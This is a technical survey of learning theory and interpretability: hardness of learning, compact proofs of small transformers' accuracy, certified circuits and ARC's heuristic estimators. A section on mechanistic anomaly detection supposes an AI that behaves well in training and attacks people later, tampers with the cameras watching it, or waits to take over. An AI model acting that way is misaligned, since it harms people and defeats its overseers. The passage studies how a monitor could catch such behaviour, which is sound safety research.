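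More general theorems concern labels that depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. Such a label can be written as g(Ux), where the matrix U reduces the d numbers in the input x to a few, and g is a function of those few. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer network can learn such labels from Gaussian inputs under broad conditions on g. It needs roughly d examples and d² steps, which is close to the best any method could do. Early training in effect multiplies the first layer's weights by the same matrix repeatedly, which turns them towards the directions that determine the label.

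Depth makes the proofs harder. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and Lee, 2026) considers data from a random grammar, in which each high-level symbol expands into several lower-level ones. It proves that a deep convolutional network can efficiently learn to recover the top symbol if it is trained one layer at a time. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a similar result for residual networks, in which each layer adds to the output of the one before.

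Engineers normally train all the layers together, which can work when training them separately does not. In an example from Barak and colleagues, a three-layer network whose neurons square their inputs can compute a four-bit parity as a parity of two-bit parities. If the first layer is trained separately, its gradient contains no information about the relevant bits, but training all the layers together worked in small experiments. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) therefore looks for a model of hierarchical learning that needs depth but works when all the layers are trained at once.

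These theorems show that training finds a hidden structure that the researchers chose and built into the data. But someone trying to interpret a language model has the weights and doesn't know what structure to look for. The theory is also far from current practice. UK AISI lists this gap as an open problem, including basic questions such as why some learning rates and batch sizes work better than others.

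### Functions that training cannot find

Other theorems show that some small networks cannot be learned efficiently from examples. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that gets random Gaussian inputs and the exact outputs of an unknown ReLU network with two hidden layers. The learner may produce any function with small average squared error.

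A statistical-query learner provably needs either more than polynomially many queries or an unrealistically small error tolerance τ. This result rules out nearly all the methods with known guarantees for learning networks, including noisy gradient descent, and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Under a cryptographic assumption called Learning with Rounding, no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed. Suppose an algorithm is given random lists of whole numbers, each with a rounded version of its dot product with a fixed secret list, modulo some number. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these rounded results from random values.

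The proof of the statistical-query bound begins with parity. A parity depends only on how many of its bits are 1, so one hidden layer of ReLUs can compute it as a zigzag function of that count. For Gaussian inputs, the construction treats the sign of each number as a bit. A ReLU network's output can't jump when an input crosses zero, so an extra layer sets the output to approximately 0 whenever an input is too close to zero for its sign to be clear. Giving each bit a random magnitude turns examples of the original parity into examples for the new network. A fast algorithm for learning the new network would therefore also learn parities fast.

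*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows, under a different cryptographic assumption, that even a network with a single hidden layer can be too hard to learn if its outputs contain a little random noise. Chen and colleagues proved, again under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some networks with a fixed number of layers are too hard to learn even when the learner can choose the inputs. This second result applies only to learners with black-box access, because someone with the weights already has a perfect copy of the network.

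An engineer could write down some settings of the weights that gradient descent couldn't find from examples, even when training a network of exactly the right shape. This limits what training can produce, but it doesn't make it possible to understand how the trained networks work.

Questions about a function can be hard to answer even when the function is easy to learn. Suppose a network has learned to multiply whole numbers correctly. We would understand it as well as we could hope to understand any network, but finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that make it output a given 600-digit number could mean factoring that number. How hard a function is to learn depends on what the training data show. As *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out, revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity, which reduces the number of examples needed from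 about n² to about n. Language models train on text that often shows intermediate steps, so they may learn functions they couldn't learn from inputs and final answers alone.

### A digest of the training run

If a network's weights are hard to read, a record of the training that produced them might help. As mentioned earlier, Eric Neyman asked whether a summary of the full record x, about as short as the model f(x), would always be as useful as x for computing the model's properties. In Aaronson's version, the record has about n² bits and the model has n.

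In the parity experiments, the digest could be the list of relevant bits. In general, f(x) is always short and determines all the properties, so the only question is how much computation it takes to work them out. ARC has a practical interest in the answer. It conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, one can estimate a network's behaviour from its weights as accurately as by sampling, with the same amount of computation. In one form of the conjecture, the explanation comes from the training process.

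Aaronson's possible counterexample is f(x) = bˣ mod N, where N is the product of two secret primes. For example, suppose N = 35, b = 3 and x = 1,000. The powers of 3 modulo 35 repeat every 12 steps, and 1,000 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12, so f(x) = 3⁴ mod 35 = 11. The properties are the values of cˣ mod N for other numbers c. For c = 2, the value is 2⁴ mod 35 = 16, which we can calculate from the remainder 4 without knowing x itself.

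(Aaronson asks for b to generate every number that shares a factor with neither prime, but no b can do this when N is a product of two different odd primes. In this case, 2 is not a power of 3 modulo 35. It is enough for the powers of b to take as long as possible to repeat, because f(x) then determines cˣ for every such c.)

For a large N, calculating cˣ from f(x) alone is difficult in a way familiar from cryptography. If c = bᵉ for some unknown e, the task is to find bˣᵉ from bˣ and bᵉ. This is the Diffie–Hellman problem, and a widely used method for exchanging secret keys relies on its difficulty.

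The short digest mentioned earlier is the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the primes. Anyone who knew that divisor could work out the primes. For example, when N = 35, the divisor is 24. Since (p − 1)(q − 1) = N + 1 − (p + q), the primes must add up to 12, so they are 5 and 7.

We lack a proof that no other digest would work. Because the digest is much shorter than the record, some different records must share a digest. Two such records would have to give the same value of cˣ for every c, and the difference between them would be enough to factor N. But such pairs might be too hard to find, as they are for cryptographic hash functions, and in that case a digest could exist without giving anyone a way to factor N.

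The example also depends on factoring being hard, so it would fail against a large quantum computer. In the comments on Aaronson's talk, Geoffroy Couteau suggested an alternative based on homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. In his version, the training process starts with an encrypted key. Aaronson found this promising but was concerned that somebody must have known the key to encrypt it, and wondered why the training record wouldn't include that step. He thinks the factoring example may avoid the problem, because one could pick N at random without anyone knowing its factors.

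## Proofs about small trained networks

A theorem can be about the particular weights that a training run produced. Its proof then only has to show that those weights carry out a certain method, without showing that training always finds it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved theorems of this kind about hundreds of small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wanted to know whether an explanation of how a network works makes proving something about its accuracy easier than checking every input.

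### From an explanation to a proof

Each theorem has the form

average score over all inputs ≥ b.

The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is the network's accuracy. The method also works for any other score that can be defined formally. The proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads the network's weights and outputs a number b. The argument shows that, for every network of the same design, b is at most the true accuracy. Running the program on the trained weights completes the proof. Since the argument is short, the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

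An explanation of the network helps with programs that fall between always outputting 0 and trying every input. For example, if the explanation is that the network ignores the order of its inputs, the program can calculate from the weights the most that order could matter, then try each combination of inputs in only one order. It counts an answer as right only if the correct option leads by more than this maximum. If the explanation is nearly true, the maximum is small and the bound loses little. If it is false, the maximum is large and the bound is low, but the bound still holds.

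Gross and colleagues compare this with ablation, an experiment in which researchers switch off the parts of a network that their explanation leaves out and check whether the behaviour remains. Researchers usually set those parts to zero or to their average value, whereas a proof must hold for the worst values the parts could take.

A proof can be both short and tight only if it uses facts about the weights that cover many inputs at once, so length and tightness together can measure understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity. AXRP's *40* (2025), an interview with Jason Gross, presents them as a way to check whether interpretability is working.

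### Finding the largest of four numbers

The main experiments use transformers with one attention step, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible lists. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

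The researchers worked out the method by studying one network closely, then confirmed it with measurements on all 151. The network computes an attention score for each number in the list and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A number's share is about 3.4 times that of a number 1 smaller, so 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48. The network then averages what the numbers contribute, weighted by their shares, and each number mostly contributes support for itself as the answer. Numbers below about 7 don't do this reliably, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly affects the answer, and neither does the direct path, a connection that carries the last number straight to the output.

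Trying every list takes about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) operations. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. Consider the list 50, 12, 30, 7. The wrong answer, 30, beats the right answer, 50, only if a sum with one term for each number in the list is positive. If we ignore order, each term depends only on that number, the last number and the two answers we are comparing. Suppose 50 beats 30 for both the list 50, 12, 12, 7 and the list 50, 30, 30, 7. Then both of their sums are negative. The sum for the original list is exactly halfway between them, so it is negative too.

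Checking lists with at most three different numbers is therefore enough, and there are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose those numbers. After allowing for order, this proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3% in about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than trying every list would take.

The saving is larger for longer lists. Gross and colleagues reused the proof on 604 more networks, some of which take lists of 20 numbers. Trying every such list would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The shorter proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

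To check fewer than 64³ cases, the program can consider only two numbers at a time, but then it has to bound some related quantities separately. Suppose one part of a network adds y to the score of an answer and another part subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 100. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −100. Moving most of what depends on y from one quantity to the other before taking the minimums reduces this error, and the explanation helps to show where this will work. In the short proofs, this raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

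There were 102 proof strategies, of which 100 were variants of this shorter kind. The table gives five of them. In it, v is the number of possible values (64), k is the length of the list (4), and d is the length of the vectors inside the network (32).

| Proof strategy | How the cost grows | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
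| Check two numbers at a time | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last three strategies take about the same amount of computation at this size. Their operation counts all include the term v²d, which comes from the copying step. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound that step without multiplying out its matrices, and they suspect this is because they do not fully understand how the step works.

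### Whether better understanding gives better bounds

To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the numbers that one would still have to find by running parts of the network as black boxes. The proof that tries every list leaves 2³⁰ of these numbers, one for each combination of list and possible answer. The second strategy in the table leaves 2¹⁴, and the shortest proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Shorter proofs thus have fewer unexplained numbers, but this is weak evidence, because a program that has more numbers to look up will take more steps.

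A better test keeps the proof strategy fixed and varies the network. Some strategies assume that the attention scores follow a single pattern, in which larger numbers score higher whatever the last number is. The 151 networks fit this pattern to different degrees, and the bounds were tighter for those that fit it more closely. For the strategies with the clearest trend, how closely a network fit the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound, and for 22% with lists of 20 numbers.

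If we compare different strategies instead, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding give weaker bounds because they also simplify the network more, and each simplification loses something. So a low bound from a very short proof doesn't by itself mean the explanation is poor.

The proofs revealed a little about the networks, for example that the direct path depends only slightly on the last number, but the researchers say they gained no really new kind of insight. The proofs also treat the weights as exact real numbers, and the researchers leave the effect of a computer's rounding to future work.

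### How small errors spoil a short proof

The largest losses come from parts of the network that look like noise. The attention scores in the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely are a good example. They come from multiplying four matrices, and the result is a 64 × 64 table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that might receive attention. One pattern dominates the table, and it raises the score by about 7 for each increase of 1 in the column number. (Dividing by √32 and exponentiating turns this into the factor of 3.4 above.)

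After the researchers remove the clear patterns from the matrices, the product of what remains is an error table. Entries in the same row differ by at most 1.85, which is too little to reverse the order of even neighbouring numbers, which are about 7 apart. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the four leftover matrices, and a shorter proof has to avoid that work.

One alternative is to measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector separately. For the four leftover matrices, the largest factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so the product of the matrices stretches a vector by at most a factor of about 30. Two entries in the same row of the product therefore differ by at most √2 times that, or about 43. This bound would be close to the truth only if each matrix turned the vector into the direction that the next one stretches most. The directions don't line up, and the product's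 true largest stretch factor is 7.6, which would give a bound of 10.7.

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is a measure of the matrix's size that takes less computation. The four norms are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and they give a bound of 2,732. The main pattern makes a difference of only about 440 between the numbers 0 and 63, so with an allowance of 2,732 the proof could not establish anything about which number gets the most attention.

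Gross and colleagues found a better method, which follows the differences within each row through the multiplication. It gives an error of 5.7 when some of the matrices are multiplied out and more patterns are removed, and 97 when none are multiplied out. An error of 97 could cancel a lead of 13 between two numbers, since 13 × 7 is only 91. The proof has to count a list as wrong whenever the runner-up is too close to the largest number, so the proven accuracy for this network falls from 64% to 29%.

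All this happens within a single attention step, and a language model has dozens of layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation, at least for a human reader, of why such errors don't build up.

### Modular addition as the area under a curve

The next step was to include an MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers with 512 MLP neurons that add two numbers modulo 59. Nanda and colleagues had shown that networks like these represent numbers as angles, and had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but how the MLP computes its outputs from its inputs was still unknown.

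Yip and colleagues fixed the attention step so that it simply averages the two inputs, a and b. For each of the network's four main frequencies k, the MLP then receives the cosine and sine of k(a + b)/2. To score a possible answer c, the network needs cos(k(a + b − c)), in which the angle is twice as large. Each neuron has its own phase φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) and adds this to the score of c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

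∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. In effect, the MLP estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle, with its position given by the neuron's phase and its width by the weights.

This explanation leads to a short proof. The relevant curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase its height differs from the rectangle's by at most 2x. Adding up these differences gives an error bound that holds for every a, b and c, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons. As a fraction of the integral's typical size, the bounds for the four frequencies were between 0.48 and 0.70. The actual errors, which the researchers found by trying every input, were between 0.03 and 0.05.

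So the bounds are 10 to 16 times too high, again because of worst-case assumptions. Where one stretch of the curve has too many rectangles and the next has too few, the errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much. They also proved less than a bound on accuracy. They write ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2, and the error bound covers only the |x| part. (The other part is linear and easy to describe separately.)

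In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Those 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of them. For that 82%, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive method.

In the method that earlier researchers had proposed for these networks, the score contains the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs, yet the networks got those pairs right. Yip and colleagues explained why. They found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and that this second response supports the correct answer for the pairs where the main response fails.

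### Circuits that provably match the network

These proofs cover a whole network, but interpretability researchers more often make claims about a subnetwork, called a circuit. They usually test such a claim by ablation on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the circuit matches the network on every input in a continuous region.

The region consists of a few images, usually three, and every image that can be made from one of them by changing each pixel by up to a fixed small amount. Throughout this region, the circuit's score for the correct class must stay within a chosen tolerance of the full network's score. To check this, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a program called α,β-CROWN to determine whether the two scores can differ by more than the tolerance. The program encloses the nonlinear functions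 between linear bounds, which gives a guaranteed range for the output. If the range is too wide, the program splits the problem into cases. A separate guarantee holds when the components outside the circuit are set to any values they would take on some input in a region.

They compared this with ordinary testing on four small image networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ordinary method found a circuit in about a quarter of a second, but only 46.5% of its circuits matched the network throughout the region. On images of airport runways, 9.5% did. The provable method's circuits are guaranteed to match, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. But each took about 50 minutes to find, or 90 minutes with the guarantee about outside components.

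The low figures for ordinary testing are probably the most useful result for other researchers, because they show that a circuit can pass a test on some images and fail on others that are almost identical. But the guarantee doesn't extend to other images of the same class. Verification is also NP-hard, so the researchers had to limit each query to 45 seconds, and between 1% and 5% of the final checks on the ordinary circuits ended without an answer.

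Hadad and colleagues also dealt with the problem that a circuit may still work after two components are removed, even if removing either one alone breaks it. Suppose a circuit has three components that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and combines them with exclusive or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Removing one copy of x₁ changes the output, but removing both does not. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on the regions, the two guarantees together ensure that adding components never breaks a working circuit, so this can't happen. Going through the components once is then enough to find a circuit from which no group can be removed without breaking it, although a smaller circuit might exist elsewhere in the network.

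### Circuits that survive a change of dataset

A circuit may also depend too much on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee against this, with a method that works with any circuit-finding algorithm. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component in the circuit if the share of runs including it exceeds a threshold τ, and excludes it if the share excluding it exceeds τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

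According to their theorem, these decisions stay the same after up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. For example, p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95 give r = 5. Suppose someone replaces five examples. The chance that a run deletes all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and in that case the replacement makes no difference. The share of runs that include a component can therefore change by at most 0.41, so a share above 0.95 stays above one half. It could still fall below τ, so the method might abstain on the new dataset, which the theorem as stated seems to rule out. The drawback of p = 0.9 is that each run uses only about a tenth of the examples. With p = 0.5 and the same τ, the formula wouldn't cover even one change.

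Anani and colleagues tested the method on image networks and on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 124 million weights. In the image networks, the certified circuits had up to 41% fewer neurons than ordinary circuits and were up to 56% more accurate on images unlike those used to find the circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate as ordinary ones.

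Those gains were measured, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Anani and colleagues prove that a search will keep finding the same circuit, so an algorithm that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would get a perfect certificate. Their proof doesn't show that the circuit behaves like the network, which Hadad and colleagues do prove for a fixed circuit.

### How far the methods reach

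| Study | What the proof covers | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Accuracy over all inputs | One attention step, lists of up to 20 numbers |
| Yip and colleagues | Error of the integral for all inputs | One layer, 512 MLP neurons |
| Hadad and colleagues | Match between circuit and network near chosen images | 72 filters in one network, about 270,000 weights in another |
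| Anani and colleagues | Stability of the circuit when the dataset changes | GPT-2 Small, about 124 million weights |

The method that works on the largest networks is the only one that proves nothing about what the network or the circuit computes. It only has to run the circuit-finding algorithm many times, so the computation it needs depends on that algorithm and not on analyzing the weights. The verifier limits the method of Hadad and colleagues. Verifiers can handle some image networks with a million weights, but transformers are still a major difficulty. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to improve as verifiers do.

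Gross and colleagues regard it as an open question whether their approach can scale. They argue that a lack of understanding is what blocks a proof, so a failed proof still shows where an explanation is incomplete. This seems right for the copying step, but less so for the noise in the attention scores, where there may be nothing more to understand. ARC funded the work but doubts that it can extend to large networks, and values the proofs mainly as a step towards alternatives.

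One such alternative is to give up certainty. Hadad and colleagues mention probabilistic guarantees as future work, and Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic arguments about what typically happens.

For the attention scores, multiplying the Frobenius norms of the four leftover matrices gives a worst-case bound of 1,932 on the norm of the error table. If we instead assume that the matrices point in unrelated directions, we divide by √32 at each of the three places where one matrix multiplies the next, which gives about 11. The true value is about 12. This estimate takes only slightly more computation than the worst-case bound, but it isn't a proof, because the calculation would still give 11 if someone had chosen the weights so that the directions lined up.

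## How to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights

The rough estimate of the attention-score error treated the directions of four matrices as unrelated because there was no evidence that they were related. Physicists and number theorists often reason like this, but they have no agreed rules for when such a guess is reasonable or how to revise it. ARC wants rules precise enough for a computer to apply to a network's weights.

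### From proofs to best guesses

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, but if we treat the two events as independent, it is about 1/ln² N. There should then be about N/ln² N twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases, so there should be infinitely many pairs, although nobody has proved it.

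These estimates start from the presumption of independence. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY by multiplying their averages, and we revise the estimate if we notice a connection. For example, we can estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime by treating the two events as independent. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. A revision can also overturn the conclusion. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

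ARC gave up on proofs for large networks because a proof has to rule out every connection that might exist. An estimate only has to account for the connections that someone has noticed.

Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. Its counterpart for proofs is a verifier, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. A heuristic estimator always gives an estimate, and any new argument can change it. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and if it is given a proof that a quantity is never negative, its estimate shouldn't be negative. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations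 for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it has been given imply that its estimate is too low, the estimate should already be higher.

More arguments don't always give a better estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and we know nothing else, so our guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof made the guess worse. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead an estimator without saying anything false.

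Sampling gives uncertain estimates too, but ARC classes it as inductive because it assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would put its average output close to 1. A deductive estimator would record those 100 outputs but leave its estimate for all other inputs unchanged until it received an argument based on the network's structure. A method that uses no random numbers can still be inductive. Gabriel Wu (2025) points out in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that testing a fixed list of pseudorandom inputs still relies on generalising from examples.

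### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

Deductive estimates are often less convincing than samples, but they come with a reason, and we can check whether that reason still applies to a new input. ARC calls this check mechanistic anomaly detection. In an interview with Filan, Mark Xu, then at ARC, discussed an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks people from then on. If training covers only the first 40 days, the system's outputs during training show nothing wrong.

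An explanation of why the system behaved well in training must cover the date check, because otherwise it would not explain why the attack never happened. So it will include the claim that the day is always below 50. On day 50 that claim becomes false, and a monitor can raise the alarm even if nobody knows what the system is about to do. The same method might catch a system that has tampered with the cameras watching it, because the pictures would still look normal but for a different reason than before.

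The difficulty is that harmless things change too, which causes false alarms. For example, the year might be 2023 throughout training and 2024 afterwards. Xu divides the problem in two. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, the monitor can flag everything it hasn't seen before. Anything that never occurred in a million samples should be rare, so the rate of false alarms should be about one in a million. This assumes the system did nothing bad on those samples.

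The harder case is when the world changes. Filan asked about an AI system that commands an army and faces its first attempted coup, which it can't handle without thinking about something new. Xu hopes that applying familiar reasoning to unfamiliar facts won't set off the alarm, just as adding larger numbers than before with the same algorithm shouldn't. Filan replied that if we describe reasoning broadly enough that learning a new board game counts as familiar, the description might also cover a system that always waits until it can take over. Xu accepted this as a valid objection. A formal theory of heuristic arguments might define what counts as the same mechanism, but ARC doesn't have one yet.

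ARC would also use the monitor during training. Training would penalise the system for outputs that a separate detector flags as catastrophic and for outputs that pass the detector for an unusual reason.

### A network small enough to do by hand

To see how an estimate can come from weights, take the network

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1),

where x is a standard Gaussian variable. The two inner neurons add up to |x|, so the network outputs the amount by which |x| exceeds 1, if it does. Its exact average output is 2(φ(1) − Φ(−1)) ≈ 0.167, where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability of a value below t. In a larger network nobody would spot such a shortcut, so let us see how close we can get without it.

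The crudest method, mean propagation, replaces every value with its average. The average of x is 0, so both inner neurons get 0, the last neuron receives −1, and the estimate is 0.

It helps to keep track of how much each value varies. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, its average output is

E[ReLU] = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s).

Each inner neuron's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If we assume these outputs are independent, the last neuron's input has mean 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202 and variance 2 × 0.341 = 0.682. If we also treat that input as Gaussian, the formula gives a mean output of 0.238.

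But the inner neurons aren't independent. For any input, one of them is 0, so their product is always 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Adding this twice brings the variance of the last neuron's input down to 0.363, and the formula now gives 0.153. This method is called covariance propagation, and Gabriel Wu describes it for MLPs in general. It models each layer as a Gaussian with the right means and covariances, works out what the next layer does to that Gaussian, and replaces the result with the closest Gaussian.

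We can compare these estimates with sampling. The output of one run has a variance of 0.123, so the average of N runs typically has an error of √(0.123/N).

| What we track | Estimate | Runs needed for a similar error |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0 | 4 |
| Means and variances | 0.238 | 24 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | 0.153 | 640 |
| The same, plus one third-order correction | 0.165 | 90,000 |

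The covariance estimate is still too low because |x| − 1 isn't Gaussian. It can't fall below −1, but it has a long tail on the right. The last row uses a quantity called a cumulant to correct for this lopsidedness.

### Cumulants, layer by layer

The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. The third is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

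The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of the average of XYZ that remains after we subtract everything due to single variables and pairs. More generally, the average of a product of k variables is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into groups, where each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. This formula defines each new cumulant in terms of the average and the lower-order cumulants.

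A cumulant is zero if its variables can be split into two sets that are independent of each other. For Gaussian variables, every cumulant of third or higher order is zero. Christiano, Neyman and Xu therefore extend the presumption of independence by treating any unknown cumulant as zero until an argument shows otherwise.

For an MLP, cumulant propagation works as follows.

1. Choose the highest order K to track. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so each has variance 1 and all their other cumulants are zero.
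2. Multiply by the weights. This step is exact. If z = Wx, then κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is the sum of WᵢₐWⱼᵦ κ(xₐ, xᵦ) over all a and b, and a cumulant of order k uses k copies of W in the same way.
3. Apply the nonlinear function σ. A Hermite expansion rewrites σ as a sum of polynomials chosen to fit as well as possible when the input is Gaussian. A formula then gives the new cumulants in terms of the old ones and the coefficients of the expansion, and the method drops the terms that matter least.
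4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the means at the output.

In the small network, the third cumulant of |x| − 1 is 0.218, and the matching coefficient for ReLU is 0.348. The correction is 0.218 × 0.348/6 ≈ 0.013, which raises the estimate from 0.153 to 0.165. Adding the term for the fourth cumulant alone would lower it to 0.158, so more information can also make this kind of estimate worse.

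Dropping terms is much safer in a wide random network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, explain this with covariances. If the inputs to two neurons are Gaussian with covariance C, the covariance of their outputs is

a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2 + a₃b₃C³/6 + …,

where the a's and b's are the coefficients for the two neurons. In a random network of width n, C is typically about 1/√n for two different neurons. If n is 10,000, C is about 0.01 and the later terms hardly matter. But when both neurons are the same one, C is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The team therefore handles cumulants with repeated neurons separately, by expanding powers of σ as well as σ itself. If K is odd, the method also tracks one number that summarises part of the next order. ARC's 2022 algorithm lacked these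 refinements, and the low error depends on them.

One can save time by tracking only the cumulants listed as important in an argument, but this can lead to impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and we haven't calculated Cov(X, Z). If we treat it as zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although a square is never negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42. The same problem arises with higher-order cumulants, and in 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no efficient remedy. Cumulant propagation therefore fails one of their six tests, respect for proofs.

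### Two theorems about random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that the method can compete with sampling. Their theorems concern an MLP with L hidden layers, where every layer has width n and none adds a constant. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The aim is to estimate the average of each output. Sampling reaches a mean squared error of about ε² with 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² steps, so the total is about n²/ε² steps.

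**Theorem 5.1.** If the number of hidden layers is fixed and every activation function σ is a polynomial, then an algorithm given the weights and ε can estimate each output with mean squared error O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²).

**Theorem 5.2.** If ε² is also O(1/n²), the procedure can run in time O(n/ε²).

O(…) means "at most a constant times", where the constant doesn't depend on n. Both results hold as n grows without limit, and the tolerance ε can shrink at the same time, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Up to constant factors, Theorem 5.1 matches sampling and Theorem 5.2 beats it by a factor of n. For example, if n = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, then n²/ε² is 10¹² and n/ε² is 10⁹, though the hidden constants could change the comparison.

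The extra condition in Theorem 5.2 comes from the number of steps each order takes. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ. It takes about nᴷ⁺¹ steps, because there are nᴷ cumulants of order K and multiplying them by the weights takes another factor of n. From K = 3 onwards, storing the cumulants more compactly saves a factor of n. This doesn't help for K = 2, so the method takes about n³ steps to reach an error of 1/n². Reaching an error of only 1/n^1.5 still requires K = 2, and therefore the same n³ steps. Sampling would take n^3.5 steps to reach that error, so the method is faster by a factor of √n instead of n.

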